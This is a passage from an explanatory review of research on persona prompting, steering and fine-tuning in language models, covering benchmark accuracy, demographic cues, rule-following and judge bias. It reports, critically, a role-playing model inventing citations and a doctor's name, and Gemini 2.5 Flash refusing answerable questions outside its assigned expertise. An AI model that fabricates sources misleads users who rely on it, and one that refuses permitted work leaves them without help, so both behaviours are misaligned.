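Training barely changed scores on school science questions but had much larger effects on other tasks. In one, the model had to decide whether an indirect reply meant yes, no, a conditional yes or something unclear. Llama 3.2 3B answered "unclear" 24% of the time at baseline, 72% after Feeling training and 3% after Thinking training. The Feeling and Thinking prompts lowered the figure to 6% and 3%, so in this model prompts separated the two personalities sharply on the questionnaire but hardly at all on this task. Feeling training also cut accuracy on the task from 59% to 24%, a far greater loss than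 any prompt caused on ARC-Easy. In the two Qwen models, training moved the share of "unclear" answers by less than 4 points.

Liu and colleagues also prompted trained models to adopt the opposite personality. They report that the trained tendency kept its direction in 102 of 138 comparisons, but that count includes cases where the models' behavior never changed. For example, both Llama models always chose an earlier payment over a later one under every condition, and each of those results counts as a tendency that kept its direction.

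### The cost of steering

Handa, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*, compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity directly. Their prompts gave example answers for all five traits, then asked for one trait. A classifier scored how strongly each method induced the trait, from 0 to 1. The table averages the changes over the five traits and gives those on the two tests in percentage points. GAIA is a set of tasks for AI assistants.

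| Model and method | Trait gain | MMLU | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, prompting | 0.69 | −7 | +8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, fine-tuning | 0.74 | −7 | −6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, steering | 0.39 | −26 | −7 |
| Llama 3 8B, prompting | 0.65 | −2 | −2 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuning | 0.75 | −1 | +2 |

In Gemma, steering induced the traits least and caused the largest average drop in accuracy, which makes it hard to accept Handa and colleagues' description of it as a competitive, lightweight alternative to fine-tuning. The drop also varied widely by trait, from 3 points on MMLU when steering towards openness to 45 when steering towards agreeableness. For high conscientiousness, the change was −7 points with prompting, +1 with fine-tuning and −43 with steering, so the method mattered far more than the trait. The researchers chose each steering strength for how well it induced the trait, and weaker steering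 might have reduced accuracy less.

The smaller differences are unreliable. GAIA had only 53 questions, so Gemma's 8-point gain from prompting amounts to about four questions. All five traits shared one baseline run for each method, so an unusually good or bad baseline would shift all five results in the same direction.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, set traits by strengthening or suppressing particular neurons, without a persona in the prompt. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, all ten settings (each trait high and low) raised average scores on an instruction-following test by 11 to 15 points. All ten also lowered scores on a set of difficult reasoning problems, by as much as 39.5 points for low extraversion. Because the high and low settings of each trait moved scores in the same direction,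 the disturbance to the neurons is a more likely cause than the personality. Steering an equal number of unrelated neurons would have tested this.

The difference between a trait's high and low settings is more informative, because both settings disturb the model. Averaged over models and tests, the high setting scored above the low one by 11.2 points for openness, 10.4 for extraversion, 6.5 for agreeableness and 5.8 for conscientiousness. For neuroticism, the low setting scored 1.9 points higher. Conscientiousness ranks fourth here, but it had by far the largest effect on GPT-4.1 when set by prompt. This fits the view that the prompt's wording about carelessness caused much of that effect, although the models here were also much smaller than GPT-4.1.

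Chen and colleagues found that 14 of 19 comparisons went in the direction that research on people suggests, such as higher scores with high openness. That agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because the high setting usually did better for four of the five traits, and most predictions favoured the high setting too.

They also propose choosing a personality for each question based on which settings worked on the most similar earlier question. On one reasoning test, this raised the reported accuracy from 54% to 79%, counting a question as correct if at least one of the recommended personalities answered it correctly. A real system would still have to pick one. In the Qwen2.5 family, steering had the largest effects on reasoning and maths at 7 billion parameters, and its effects were close to noise at 14 billion.

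## Expert roles and irrelevant personal details on questions with right answers

In experiments, expert personas have usually changed accuracy very little, while some other personas have lowered it a good deal. An expert persona could more plausibly improve accuracy than a Big Five setting could. Physicists write more correct physics than most people, so "you are a physicist" might steer a model towards the better parts of what it has learned. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all suggested such roles in their prompting advice.

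A lower score can have several causes. A model told to play a toddler may answer like one, which is arguably what the user asked for. Role-play doesn't explain why a model would get more algebra wrong when told that its name is Gustavo. Almost any change to a prompt also changes some answers, so a score can move by a few points whatever the added words mean.

### 162 roles and no general gain

In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tried 162 roles on 2,410 MMLU questions from 26 subjects. The roles were 112 occupations, such as software engineer, and 50 relationships, such as mother or boss. The current version of the paper covers four families of open models: Flan-T5, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5.

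No role significantly improved accuracy across the models compared with asking the question without a role. Where a role made a difference, it mostly lowered accuracy, and none of the 162 roles significantly changed the accuracy of the 7- and 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. Roles that matched the subject, such as a lawyer for law questions, did better than roles that didn't, but only by 0.4 percentage points, or about ten questions in 2,410.

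Zheng and colleagues then tried to predict which role would work best for each question. One method picked the role closest in meaning to the question, and others used trained classifiers. Most did only slightly better than picking a role at random, and with Qwen2.5 they did worse.

Choosing the best role for each question with hindsight would have raised accuracy significantly, but this is weak evidence that the roles help, because random guessing could also produce such a gain. Suppose a model doesn't know an answer and each new role makes it pick one of four options at random. The chance that at least one of ten roles produces the right answer is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%, and with 162 roles it is practically certain. Zheng and colleagues also conclude that the effect of a role may be largely random.

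### Expert personas on harder questions

*Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) used harder questions and newer models. It included the 198 multiple-choice questions in GPQA Diamond, which cover biology, physics and chemistry, and on which people with a PhD in the relevant subject score about 65%. It also included 300 engineering, law and chemistry questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. Six OpenAI and Google models answered every question 25 times under each prompt. Each expert persona was a world-class expert in the question's field, a neighbouring field (mathematics for a physics question) or an unrelated one (economics).

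On GPQA, no expert persona significantly raised any model's accuracy, even when the expert's field matched the question's. On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models showed no significant gain from any expert, and Basil and colleagues counted nine significant drops. The sixth model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did better with all five expert personas they report for it. The engineering expert raised its score by 8.9 percentage points (confidence interval 3.3 to 14.8). Specialist knowledge is an unlikely cause, since experts in different fields all helped. The newer Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no such gain.

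Gemini 2.5 Flash often declined to answer when its assigned expertise didn't match the question, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise. It refused in 10.56 of 25 attempts on average. If refusals count as wrong answers, that rate would lower a model's accuracy from 70% to about 40%, even if its reasoning were no worse.

The experiment's baseline was not quite free of persona text, because the system prompt already described the model as "a very intelligent assistant". The confidence intervals Basil and colleagues give also extend about 6 points either side of the estimate, so a real gain of 1 or 2 points would probably have gone unnoticed.

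Zhuang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found gains of about that size in one of the six open models they tested in *Cognitive Enhancement*. The models answered questions from MMLU and MMLU-Redux, a corrected selection of MMLU questions, with and without an expert role that matched the subject. Changes are in percentage points.

| Model | MMLU: change | MMLU: subjects better / worse | MMLU-Redux: change | MMLU-Redux: subjects better / worse |
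|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 27 / 26 | −0.2 | 14 / 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0 | 28 / 22 | +0.3 | 16 / 12 |
| Qwen3-14B | +0.2 | 31 / 17 | +1.2 | 19 / 6 |
| Qwen3-32B | +1.5 | 34 / 14 | +1.8 | 22 / 4 |
| Llama 3 8B | +0.7 | 27 / 23 | −1.5 | 8 / 20 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.1 | 25 / 25 | +0.9 | 19 / 8 |

Within the Qwen3 family, larger models gained more. Lennart Meincke, one of the *Playing Pretend* researchers, told Penn Today the opposite, that personas matter less now than people assumed when language models were new. Four models from one family are not enough to establish a trend, especially as the two tests share questions. The 2026 study *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* instead reports losses on MMLU, with shorter expert personas doing less damage than longer ones.

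The language of the role mattered at least as much as the role itself. Zhuang and colleagues translated the role into seven other languages and left the questions in English. Qwen3-32B scored between 83.4% and 85.8% on MMLU-Redux with the translated roles, and 83.4% with no role. With the role in Khmer, Llama 3 8B dropped from 53.9% to 24.9%, about the level of guessing.

They also tested whether describing the expert in more detail would help, using seven subjects in which a role had lowered Qwen3-4B's scores. A simple role lowered the scores by 5.6% on average, a fuller description by 1.9% and the richest by 0.7%. But because they chose these subjects for their poor results, which are usually partly due to chance, almost any rewording would probably have brought the scores back towards the baseline.

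### Roles that imply ignorance

Basil and colleagues also assigned three roles with little knowledge: a layperson with no training in the subject, a young child who sometimes mixes things up, and a toddler who thinks the moon is made of cheese. On GPQA, all three roles lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini, and the toddler role also lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o. On MMLU-Pro, the toddler and layperson roles lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

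The young child persona raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's GPQA score by 9.8 points (p = 0.005), the only significant gain from any persona on that test. Basil and colleagues call it a quirk of the model, but it could also be chance. They made several dozen comparisons on GPQA. If those were independent and no persona had any effect, the probability of at least one p-value that low would be perhaps one in five.

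The toddler prompt describes someone with false beliefs, much as the low-conscientiousness adjectives described someone careless. A plain role can have far less effect. In *When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus*, Sarapat, Ruangtanusak and colleagues (2026) collected 1,568 multiple-choice exam questions at four levels, from elementary school to A-level, the British exams taken at about 18. Three small reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering, answered the questions in six roles, from kindergarten student to university teacher. When the role was only a sentence such as "You are a kindergarten student", each model's average accuracy stayed within 0.6 points of its score with no role. Two larger Gemma models also scored about the same in every role.

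The table separates questions above the role's level from those within it. A model that plays the role faithfully should have low accuracy on the first group, where guessing would give 25%.

| Prompt | Gemma 4 E4B: above / within | Qwen3.5-4B: above / within | OLMo 3 7B: above / within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role only | 84.4% / 91.2% | 89.8% / 93.1% | 81.1% / 88.1% |
| Role, with "idk" for questions that are too hard | 37.2% / 78.8% | 43.4% / 92.0% | 80.2% / 87.8% |
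| Role rules, with a reminder at the start of the model's answer | 49.8% / 87.0% | 52.7% / 87.3% | 24.9% / 51.1% |

Allowing models to say "idk" worked well for Qwen, less cleanly for Gemma and not at all for OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Much of the drop in the second row probably comes from models declining to answer rather than making childlike mistakes. In the third row, Sarapat and colleagues wrote the opening of the model's answer themselves so that it began by recalling its role. This finally limited what OLMo answered, but OLMo then also failed many questions its character should have been able to answer.

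These results make it harder to explain why the layperson persona did worse in o4-mini, which is also a reasoning model. Saying that the character lacks the relevant knowledge doesn't seem to be enough to cause the drop. When Sarapat and colleagues added a description of what each role could and couldn't do, accuracy on questions above the role's level fell by at most 2.5 points.

### What a persona ought to change

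When a user assigns a model a role, some of the resulting changes in accuracy are welcome and others are faults. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) sets out three requirements and a measure for each.

| Requirement | Measure | Result that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise should help, or at least do no harm | Accuracy with the expert persona minus accuracy with no persona | Zero or higher |
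| Irrelevant attributes should not matter | The same difference for the worst persona in a group, such as twelve names | Zero |
| Relevant attributes should have their expected effect | Rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the expected and actual order of the personas | Above zero |

Kendall's τ compares the personas in pairs:

τ = (pairs in the expected order − pairs in the wrong order) ÷ all pairs

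Six levels of education, from uneducated to graduate, make 15 pairs. If accuracy rises with education except that the graduate persona scores just below the college-educated one, 14 pairs are in the right order and one is wrong, so τ is (14 − 1) ÷ 15, or 0.87.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested nine open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families on 27 tasks covering factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Depending on the model and the type of expert, expert personas improved performance or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of the tasks. The best case was Llama 3.1 70B with moderately specialised experts, which improved in 37% of tasks and got significantly worse in none. With very specialised experts, Gemma 2 27B got worse in 22% of tasks and improved in half as many.

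Averaged over models and tasks, the more specialised expert personas brought significant gains and the general ones did not. Another model had written the specialised personas to fit each question, so they could contain hints. For example, "You are an expert in elastic collisions" identifies the relevant part of physics. In a task that tests whether a model will follow a passage that contradicts what it knows, a sample persona is good at applying the passage "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge". This is an instruction for getting the answer right, and it would probably work just as well without the persona.

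Relevant attributes had roughly the expected effects, but the effects were small. Each extra level of education added 0.7 percentage points on average, each step in specialisation 0.8, and each step closer to the task's subject 0.2. At that rate, a graduate persona would beat an uneducated one by only about 3.5 points. Because τ ignores the size of the differences, a model can meet the third requirement perfectly even if its uneducated persona solves nearly as many problems as its graduate persona.

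### Names and favourite colours

To test the second requirement, Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave the model one of twelve names ("Your name is Gustavo") or one of six favourite colours. Accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case. The worst name or colour made a significant difference, usually a harmful one, in 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of detail.

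Looking only at the worst persona in each group exaggerates the problem. Suppose names and colours make no real difference, and each has an independent 2.5% chance of scoring significantly low. The worst of twelve names would then look harmful in 1 − 0.975¹² = 26% of tasks, and the worst of six colours in 14%. Chance could explain the lowest figure, 14% for colours in Qwen2.5 3B, but not the 59% for colours in Llama 3.1 70B or for names in Llama 3.1 8B. Names and colours also lowered accuracy significantly on average, not just in the worst case.

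Some of the damage may come from how answers were extracted rather than from worse knowledge or reasoning. A program looked for set patterns, so it could have missed a correct answer when a persona made the model more chatty. In 3% to 14% of tasks, depending on the model, accuracy was significantly above the baseline even with the worst-performing name or colour. In those tasks, adding a sentence to the prompt apparently mattered more than its content.

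They tried three remedies:

- Instruction: the prompt tells the model to use relevant expertise and ignore attributes that don't bear on the task.
- Refinement: the model answers without a persona, then revises its answer in character.
- Both: the model revises its answer under the same instructions.

Overall, these made expert personas less useful and didn't reduce the harm from irrelevant details. They worked only in the two largest models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, where names and colours did less harm and expert personas still did none overall. Refinement also tended to weaken the effects of relevant attributes, presumably because the second answer stays close to the first. Someone who only wants a correct answer can get the same protection more easily by leaving the name out.

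Irrelevant details about the user can also affect output. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026), demographic cues about the user lowered accuracy by up to seven percentage points on a dataset from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Names and invented chat histories generally moved results further from the baseline than stating the user's demographics directly. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) found that models often referred to the user's demographics in their reasoning and replies to programming problems, but seemed to adapt mainly their language and style, not the technical content.

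### Demographic personas in agent tasks

An agent completes a task over many steps, so one early change can affect every later step. In *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, Cao, Sun and Yue (2025) gave three models 23 personas defined by gender, race or origin, religion, or profession. The agents did simulated household chores, shopped online, played a card game, ran commands on a computer and queried databases.

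Most scores on the computer and database tasks changed by no more than a few points. Scores on the card game, shown here out of 100, changed far more.

| Persona | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2 | 71.2 | 61.7 |
| Black | 70.9 | 65.6 | 45.8 |
| White | 66.7 | 77.0 | 37.9 |
| Asian | 67.0 | 47.8 | 57.9 |
| From Africa | 70.6 | 45.0 | 45.5 |
| From Europe | 70.1 | 58.7 | 52.0 |
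| From America | 59.1 | 59.4 | 49.6 |

GPT-4o-mini lost up to 19.1 points and DeepSeek-V3 up to 26.2. The White persona did best of the six in DeepSeek-V3 and worst in Qwen3, while GPT-4o-mini did worst as someone from America. This pattern doesn't fit any obvious social stereotype, though Cao and colleagues attribute such changes to stereotypes.

The score fell in 17 of the 18 cases, and the average loss was similar in all three models, at 11 to 14 points. This suggests that much of the harm came from something the personas had in common. Every persona prompt included an extra exchange before the task, absent from the baseline, in which the user assigned the role and a scripted reply agreed to help. A version with the same exchange but no demographic detail would have shown how much of the loss came from race or origin.

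The evidence for stereotypes in household tasks is weaker still. GPT-4o-mini scored 12% below its baseline with a male persona and 8% above it with a female one. Cao and colleagues link this gap to beliefs about men's domestic skills. All the published scores for this test are even-numbered percentages, so it probably had 50 tasks. In that case, the model completed about 23 with the male persona and 28 with the female one. They report no significance tests, and a difference of five tasks could easily be due to chance.

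### Questions on Igbo culture

Demographic cues might be more useful when the questions are about a particular community. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) wrote 296 multiple-choice questions about the customs of the Igbo, a people of southern Nigeria, and had native speakers check them. The models answered with no persona and as ten Igbo characters: a teenage boy, a married woman, a married man, a widow and a professor, each in two versions from different states. The correct answer was the same for every character.

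| Model | No persona | Average with persona | Change (points) | Personas with a significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.8% | 70.2% | +10.4 | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 91.7% | 93.3% | +1.6 | 7 of 10 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 89.6% | 89.9% | +0.3 | 0 of 10 |
| Llama 3 8B Lite | 71.6% | 71.8% | +0.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 98.2% | 98.3% | +0.1 | 0 of 10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.5% | 78.6% | −2.9 | 9 of 10 |
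| AfriqueQwen 14B | 93.2% | 87.7% | −5.5 | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 45.9% | 37.4% | −8.5 | 10 of 10 |

GPT-OSS 20B, the small open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI in the last row, often used up its word limit on reasoning and returned nothing, which counted as wrong. This happened in 60.5% of its responses. When it did answer, it was right 97% of the time, so the last row has little to do with culture. The personas may just have made it reach the limit more often.

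Uzor and colleagues used McNemar's test, which looks only at the questions where the two prompts gave different results. If a persona corrects b answers and spoils c, the statistic is:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. A persona that corrects 60 wrong answers and makes 40 correct ones wrong gets 3.61, so even a net gain of 20 questions could be chance. Each question appeared in three combinations of English and Igbo, and the test treated these as independent, so the results look more certain than they are. Even if the statistics were divided by three, a rough and severe correction, all ten effects in Llama 3.1 8B and all ten in AfriqueQwen would still be significant. These effects are very unlikely to be noise, and they run in opposite directions in the two models.

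Whether the model played a character mattered much more than which character it played. Every persona raised Llama 3.1 8B's score by at least 8 points, while the professor scored less than 5 points higher than the widow. Scores for characters from the two states differed by at most 0.6 points in every model. Uzor and colleagues suggest that a persona made Llama 3.1 8B answer more carefully, and that AfriqueQwen, which has extra training on African languages, works best with direct questions. They did not test a neutral instruction of the same length, so Llama's gain may not have required an Igbo character.

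## Role instructions in open-ended tasks

Expert personas rarely help a model answer more exam questions correctly. But people who assign a role often want a plan, a report or some code, which can't be marked against an answer key. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested roles on such requests in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*. In most of the eight models, a role made the answers deeper and more complete, according to a model judge. In all eight, it also made the model much worse at following explicit formatting rules.

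### Real requests with and without the role

Ji and colleagues searched two collections of real chatbot conversations, ShareGPT and WildChat, for messages in which a user assigned a role and then asked for something substantial. They rewrote each request as a pair, with and without the role, and discarded tasks that depended on the role. In one pair, the only difference was the phrase "as a data scientist".

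Both versions had the same one to three format rules, such as a word limit, a forbidden word or a fixed closing phrase. A program checked each answer, which passed only if it followed every rule. Each model answered about 1,340 pairs of requests. Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, played the user for up to five turns.

Qwen3.5-397B was also the judge. For each quality it worked through a checklist of three to seven yes-or-no questions, which a model had written from the version without the role. The same checklist applied to both answers:

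score = 1 + 4 × share of questions passed

An answer that passes four of five questions scores 4.2. Expert depth covers priorities, trade-offs and awareness of unusual cases. Completeness, which the paper calls procedural fidelity, measures whether the user gets a finished product instead of an outline. Scores in the table's last column are higher when an answer avoids statistics, names, citations and other specifics that the conversation doesn't support. The judge didn't look anything up, so an unsupported figure counts against an answer whether it is true or invented.

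| Model | Obeys all format rules: no role | With role | Change in expert depth | Change in completeness | Change in avoiding unsupported detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 76.9% | 52.4% | +0.99 | +0.69 | −0.12 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80.3% | 53.4% | +0.92 | +0.63 | −0.08 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 80.3% | 53.2% | +0.98 | +0.63 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 84.5% | 55.6% | +0.96 | +0.80 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4% | 58.3% | +0.39 | +0.51 | +0.05 |
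| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.9% | 58.0% | −0.01 | −0.24 | −0.05 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.4% | 60.1% | +0.53 | +0.19 | −0.08 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.0% | 58.9% | +0.05 | +0.19 | −0.04 |

Ji and colleagues report changes in checklist scores as percentages of five, so the largest gain in expert depth, 0.99, appears in their main table as 19.8 points. The gain in depth was large in the Qwen models, moderate in Gemini and GPT-5.4, and too small in Llama to distinguish from zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing from a role, and its answers became less complete and less accurate. Its depth score without a role was 3.26, almost the same as Gemini's 3.28, so a high starting score doesn't explain why it failed to improve.

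The most striking result is that rule-following fell by 17 to 30 percentage points when models were given a role, a measure that doesn't depend on a judge. Without a role, the models scored between 75% and 89%. With one, models as different as a 4-billion-parameter model and Gemini 3 Flash both scored between 52% and 60%. Something the role prompts had in common may have caused part of the drop, whichever model was answering. Checking whether the same requests failed in every model would help settle this. The losses were largest for rules that apply throughout the text, such as required keywords and word counts, and smaller for rules about titles and section labels.

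A role can make a model's output worse even if it doesn't imply expertise. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play fictional characters such as the computer HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat. On another program-checked test of format rules, the models did worse when playing these characters than with no persona in most rounds of a long conversation. The gap narrowed as models got larger, whereas in Ji's four Qwen models it widened slightly, from 24.5 points to 28.9.

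### An analyst and a rule against commas

One of Ji's examples shows how a role can lead a model to break a rule it has understood. A user wanted a regular expression (a pattern for searching text) to find mentions of a thirteenth-month salary in German documents. The answer could not contain commas.

Without a role, the model returned only the pattern and passed the no-comma rule. As an analyst, it introduced the pattern, explained its parts and added a note on usage. This response contained four commas, the first right after "As an analyst". In the note, the model even pointed out that the pattern had no commas, so it had applied the rule to the pattern but not to the prose around it. Ji and colleagues conclude that the habit of explaining, which suits an analyst, competed with the user's instruction.

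The format check doesn't test whether the answer works. The pattern that passed would miss "13. Monatsgehalt", the usual German term, because it allows "Monats" only with a hyphen after it. The analyst's answer failed the check but did mention that term. A user who pastes the reply straight into a program needs the bare pattern, but someone who wants to understand it may well prefer the analyst's answer.

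### Whether roles add unsupported detail

Ji and colleagues also write in their abstract that roles increase unsupported detail, but their main table supports this only weakly. The score fell clearly in five models, by 0.12 points at most, barely changed in two and improved in GPT-5.4. Nearly all the scores were above 4.6 out of 5 with or without a role.

Direct comparisons look worse for roles. In the six models with such results, the judge preferred the answer with the role on this point only 22% to 36% of the time. It is unclear how Ji and colleagues counted ties, which could be common when neither answer invents anything.

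Length explains much of the remaining difference. Answers with a role were longer, which left more room for unsupported claims. In the Qwen models, the difference disappeared once Ji and colleagues adjusted for length. They argue, reasonably, that the role caused the extra length, so the additional claims still result from using it. The total number of unsupported claims also matters to someone who has to check every figure in a report, whatever the rate per page.

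An extreme case shows how refusals affect these scores. A user asked for a detailed medical case study of a named woman, with references to images. Without a role, the model refused, partly because the images didn't exist. As a "Medical Researcher", it wrote the study, and in later turns it cited an article by Smith and Doe and added a doctor's name for approval. Expert depth rose from 1 to 5, while the score for avoiding unsupported detail fell from 5 to 2.6. A refusal gets the lowest score for depth and the highest for avoiding unsupported detail, so any role that makes refusals rarer will seem to increase both depth and unsupported detail.

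### Depth against clarity

Expert roles can also make answers harder to read. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini on 1,140 open-ended questions with no role, with a general expert role and with a detailed role chosen from a set of 38. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers out of 5.

| Prompt | Expert depth | Clarity | Accuracy | Average of six scores |
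|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.05 | 4.39 |
| General expert | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.05 | 4.37 |
| Detailed role, chosen by a model | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.01 | 4.38 |

Almost none of the change shows up in the average. The detailed roles did slightly better than no role on requests for advice (4.40 against 4.38) and worse on requests for an explanation (4.32 against 4.44). The lower score for explanations makes sense if someone asks how interest rates affect inflation and gets an economist's caveats. But the differences are small, all the answers came from one older model, and no people rated them.

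### Personas that raise some scores and lower others

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* covers both kinds of task. It tests six older models with 12 personas written in three lengths, from about 150 tokens down to about five ("You are a mathematician"). One test is MT-Bench, which has 80 two-part questions in eight categories. A model judge scores each answer from 1 to 10.

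The long expert personas raised scores in five categories (writing, role-play, reasoning, information extraction and science) and lowered them in mathematics, coding and the humanities. The largest changes were +0.65 for extraction and −0.65 for coding. On MMLU, the five-token personas lowered accuracy from 71.6% to 68.0%, and the long ones to 66.3%. With a long "safety monitor" persona, the model refused 70.9% of jailbreak attempts (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), up from 53.2%. The researchers didn't test whether it also refused harmless requests.

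They attribute the split to training, arguing that a persona strengthens the style, formatting and caution a model acquires in post-training but interferes with recall of what it learned in pretraining.

The split into five gains and three losses is uncertain because each category has only ten questions, and the margins of error are often around 0.4 or 0.5 points, as large as the gain for reasoning. Most of the figures match the results for Qwen2.5-7B in the paper's full table, but that table shows a gain of only 0.20 for extraction and a loss of 0.85 for the humanities. With Mistral 7B, expert personas lowered the scores in all eight categories, including writing and role-play.

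Some of the losses on MMLU may not be failures of recall either. The researchers compared the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A to D, and a persona can change these probabilities without affecting the information stored in the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on social science questions fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

### Teaching a model when to use a persona

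If personas help with some requests and harm others, a model could in principle learn to use them selectively. The same researchers built a method called PRISM to do this, using only the model itself and a list of subjects and behaviours. It has five stages:

1. For each of the 12 personas, the model writes requests that ought to benefit from it.
2. The model answers each request twice, with the persona and without it.
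3. The model compares its two answers, then compares them again in the opposite order. The persona wins only if the model picks that answer both times.
4. These results train a gate, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity after its first layer and estimates whether a persona would help with the request.
5. An adapter, a small set of extra weights, learns to reproduce the winning answers without the persona in the prompt. It does this by matching the word probabilities that the model had when the persona was there.

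For each new request, the gate outputs a number from 0 to 1. If the number is 0.5 or above, the gate turns on the adapter; otherwise, the original model answers without it. One adapter holds everything learned from all 12 personas, so PRISM never chooses between individual personas, such as a lawyer and a physicist.

For Qwen2.5-7B, the persona won in 282 of the 600 training examples. The gate's final accuracy was 68.8%, compared with 53% for always predicting that the persona would lose. It still separated the tests fairly well, switching the adapter on for about 6% of MMLU questions and 73% to 78% of harmful requests.

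| Model and method | MT-Bench | MMLU | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no persona | 7.56 | 71.7% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, expert prompts | 7.53 | 69.0% | 67.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PRISM | 7.76 | 71.7% | 63.7% |
| Mistral 7B, no persona | 8.74 | 59.8% | 85.5% |
| Mistral 7B, expert prompts | 7.16 | 58.4% | 87.4% |
| Mistral 7B, PRISM | 8.99 | 59.8% | 87.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no persona | 7.23 | 68.4% | 52.9% |
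| Llama 3.1 8B, expert prompts | 7.46 | 46.3% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PRISM | 7.76 | 68.4% | 52.9% |

PRISM recovered all the MMLU accuracy lost with expert prompts. It kept about half of the gain in refusals in Qwen, most of it in Mistral and none in Llama. Its MT-Bench scores were higher than with either alternative, but the standard error of such a difference is about 0.2 points, based on a rough calculation from the paper's margins. The improvement over no persona is convincing only in Llama.

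The gate may matter less than the design suggests. When the researchers trained an adapter that was always on, MMLU accuracy in Mistral and Llama stayed within 0.1 points of the original, so the gate could prevent a sizable loss only in Qwen, where the adapter lowered accuracy by 4.3 points. In two models trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the gate sent over 97% of requests to the original model, so PRISM rarely used its adapter. All the PRISM models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and nobody has shown that a current frontier model would benefit.

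### Whether judges reward expert-sounding prose

Model judges measured most of these gains, and an expert persona changes the features of an answer that can sway those judges. PRISM reports that its science persona adds no facts but moves the answer towards a format the judge expects.

The researchers also ran into this problem themselves in an early version of stage 3, where the model scored each answer separately. Mistral preferred the answers it wrote as a mathematician in 68 of 100 cases, but with that persona its MT-Bench mathematics score, given by a different judge, fell from 9.05 to 6.10. The researchers blamed a preference for long answers and switched to comparing the two answers in both orders. This cancels any bias toward whichever answer comes first, but a judge biased toward length can still pick the longer answer both times.

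Confident wording also affects scores. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite 504 research papers in a more confident and a less confident style while keeping the content the same. Model reviewers consistently favoured the more confident versions. This preference may partly be a penalty for hedging, because the less confident versions had 13.6 hedging expressions per thousand words, compared with 1.5 in the originals. An expert persona that adds caveats might therefore score lower because of them.

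Formatting can matter even more. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five LLM judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with formatting such as headings and bullet points. On 30 of the pairs, four of the judges chose the formatted answer 73% to 97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human annotators. The judges differed more on length. Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemini models favoured padded answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter ones.

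The word "expert" can by itself affect how a judge rates an answer. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), GPT-4o compared two answers, one labelled as an expert's and the other as from an unknown source. Swapping the labels shifted its verdicts by 18% on a set of everyday questions. The label "human" shifted them by 7%. An answer that opens with "As a cardiologist" carries a similar label, even if the judge never sees the prompt.

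Length is the easiest of these influences to control for, and Ji and colleagues did so in two ways for the Qwen models. They first kept only pairs in which the answer with the role was 0.8 to 1.2 times as long as the answer without it. They then used all the pairs and estimated the role's effect at equal length.

| Change with a role | All pairs | Similar length only | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
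| Expert depth | +0.97 | +0.46 | +0.36 |
| Completeness | +0.69 | +0.23 | +0.21 |
| Avoiding unsupported detail | −0.06 | +0.05 | −0.01 |

More than half of the gain in depth was associated with longer answers, though the remaining gain is still clearly above zero. Adjusting for length may remove too much, since some of the added text will have been useful. But judges can also reward length that adds nothing. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which long answers still received high scores when paired with unrelated questions.

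The loss in rule-following didn't depend on length. In Ji's regression, a role cut the odds of obeying a rule to about an eighth, with or without adjusting for length. That is a larger reduction than the main table implies for any single model, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

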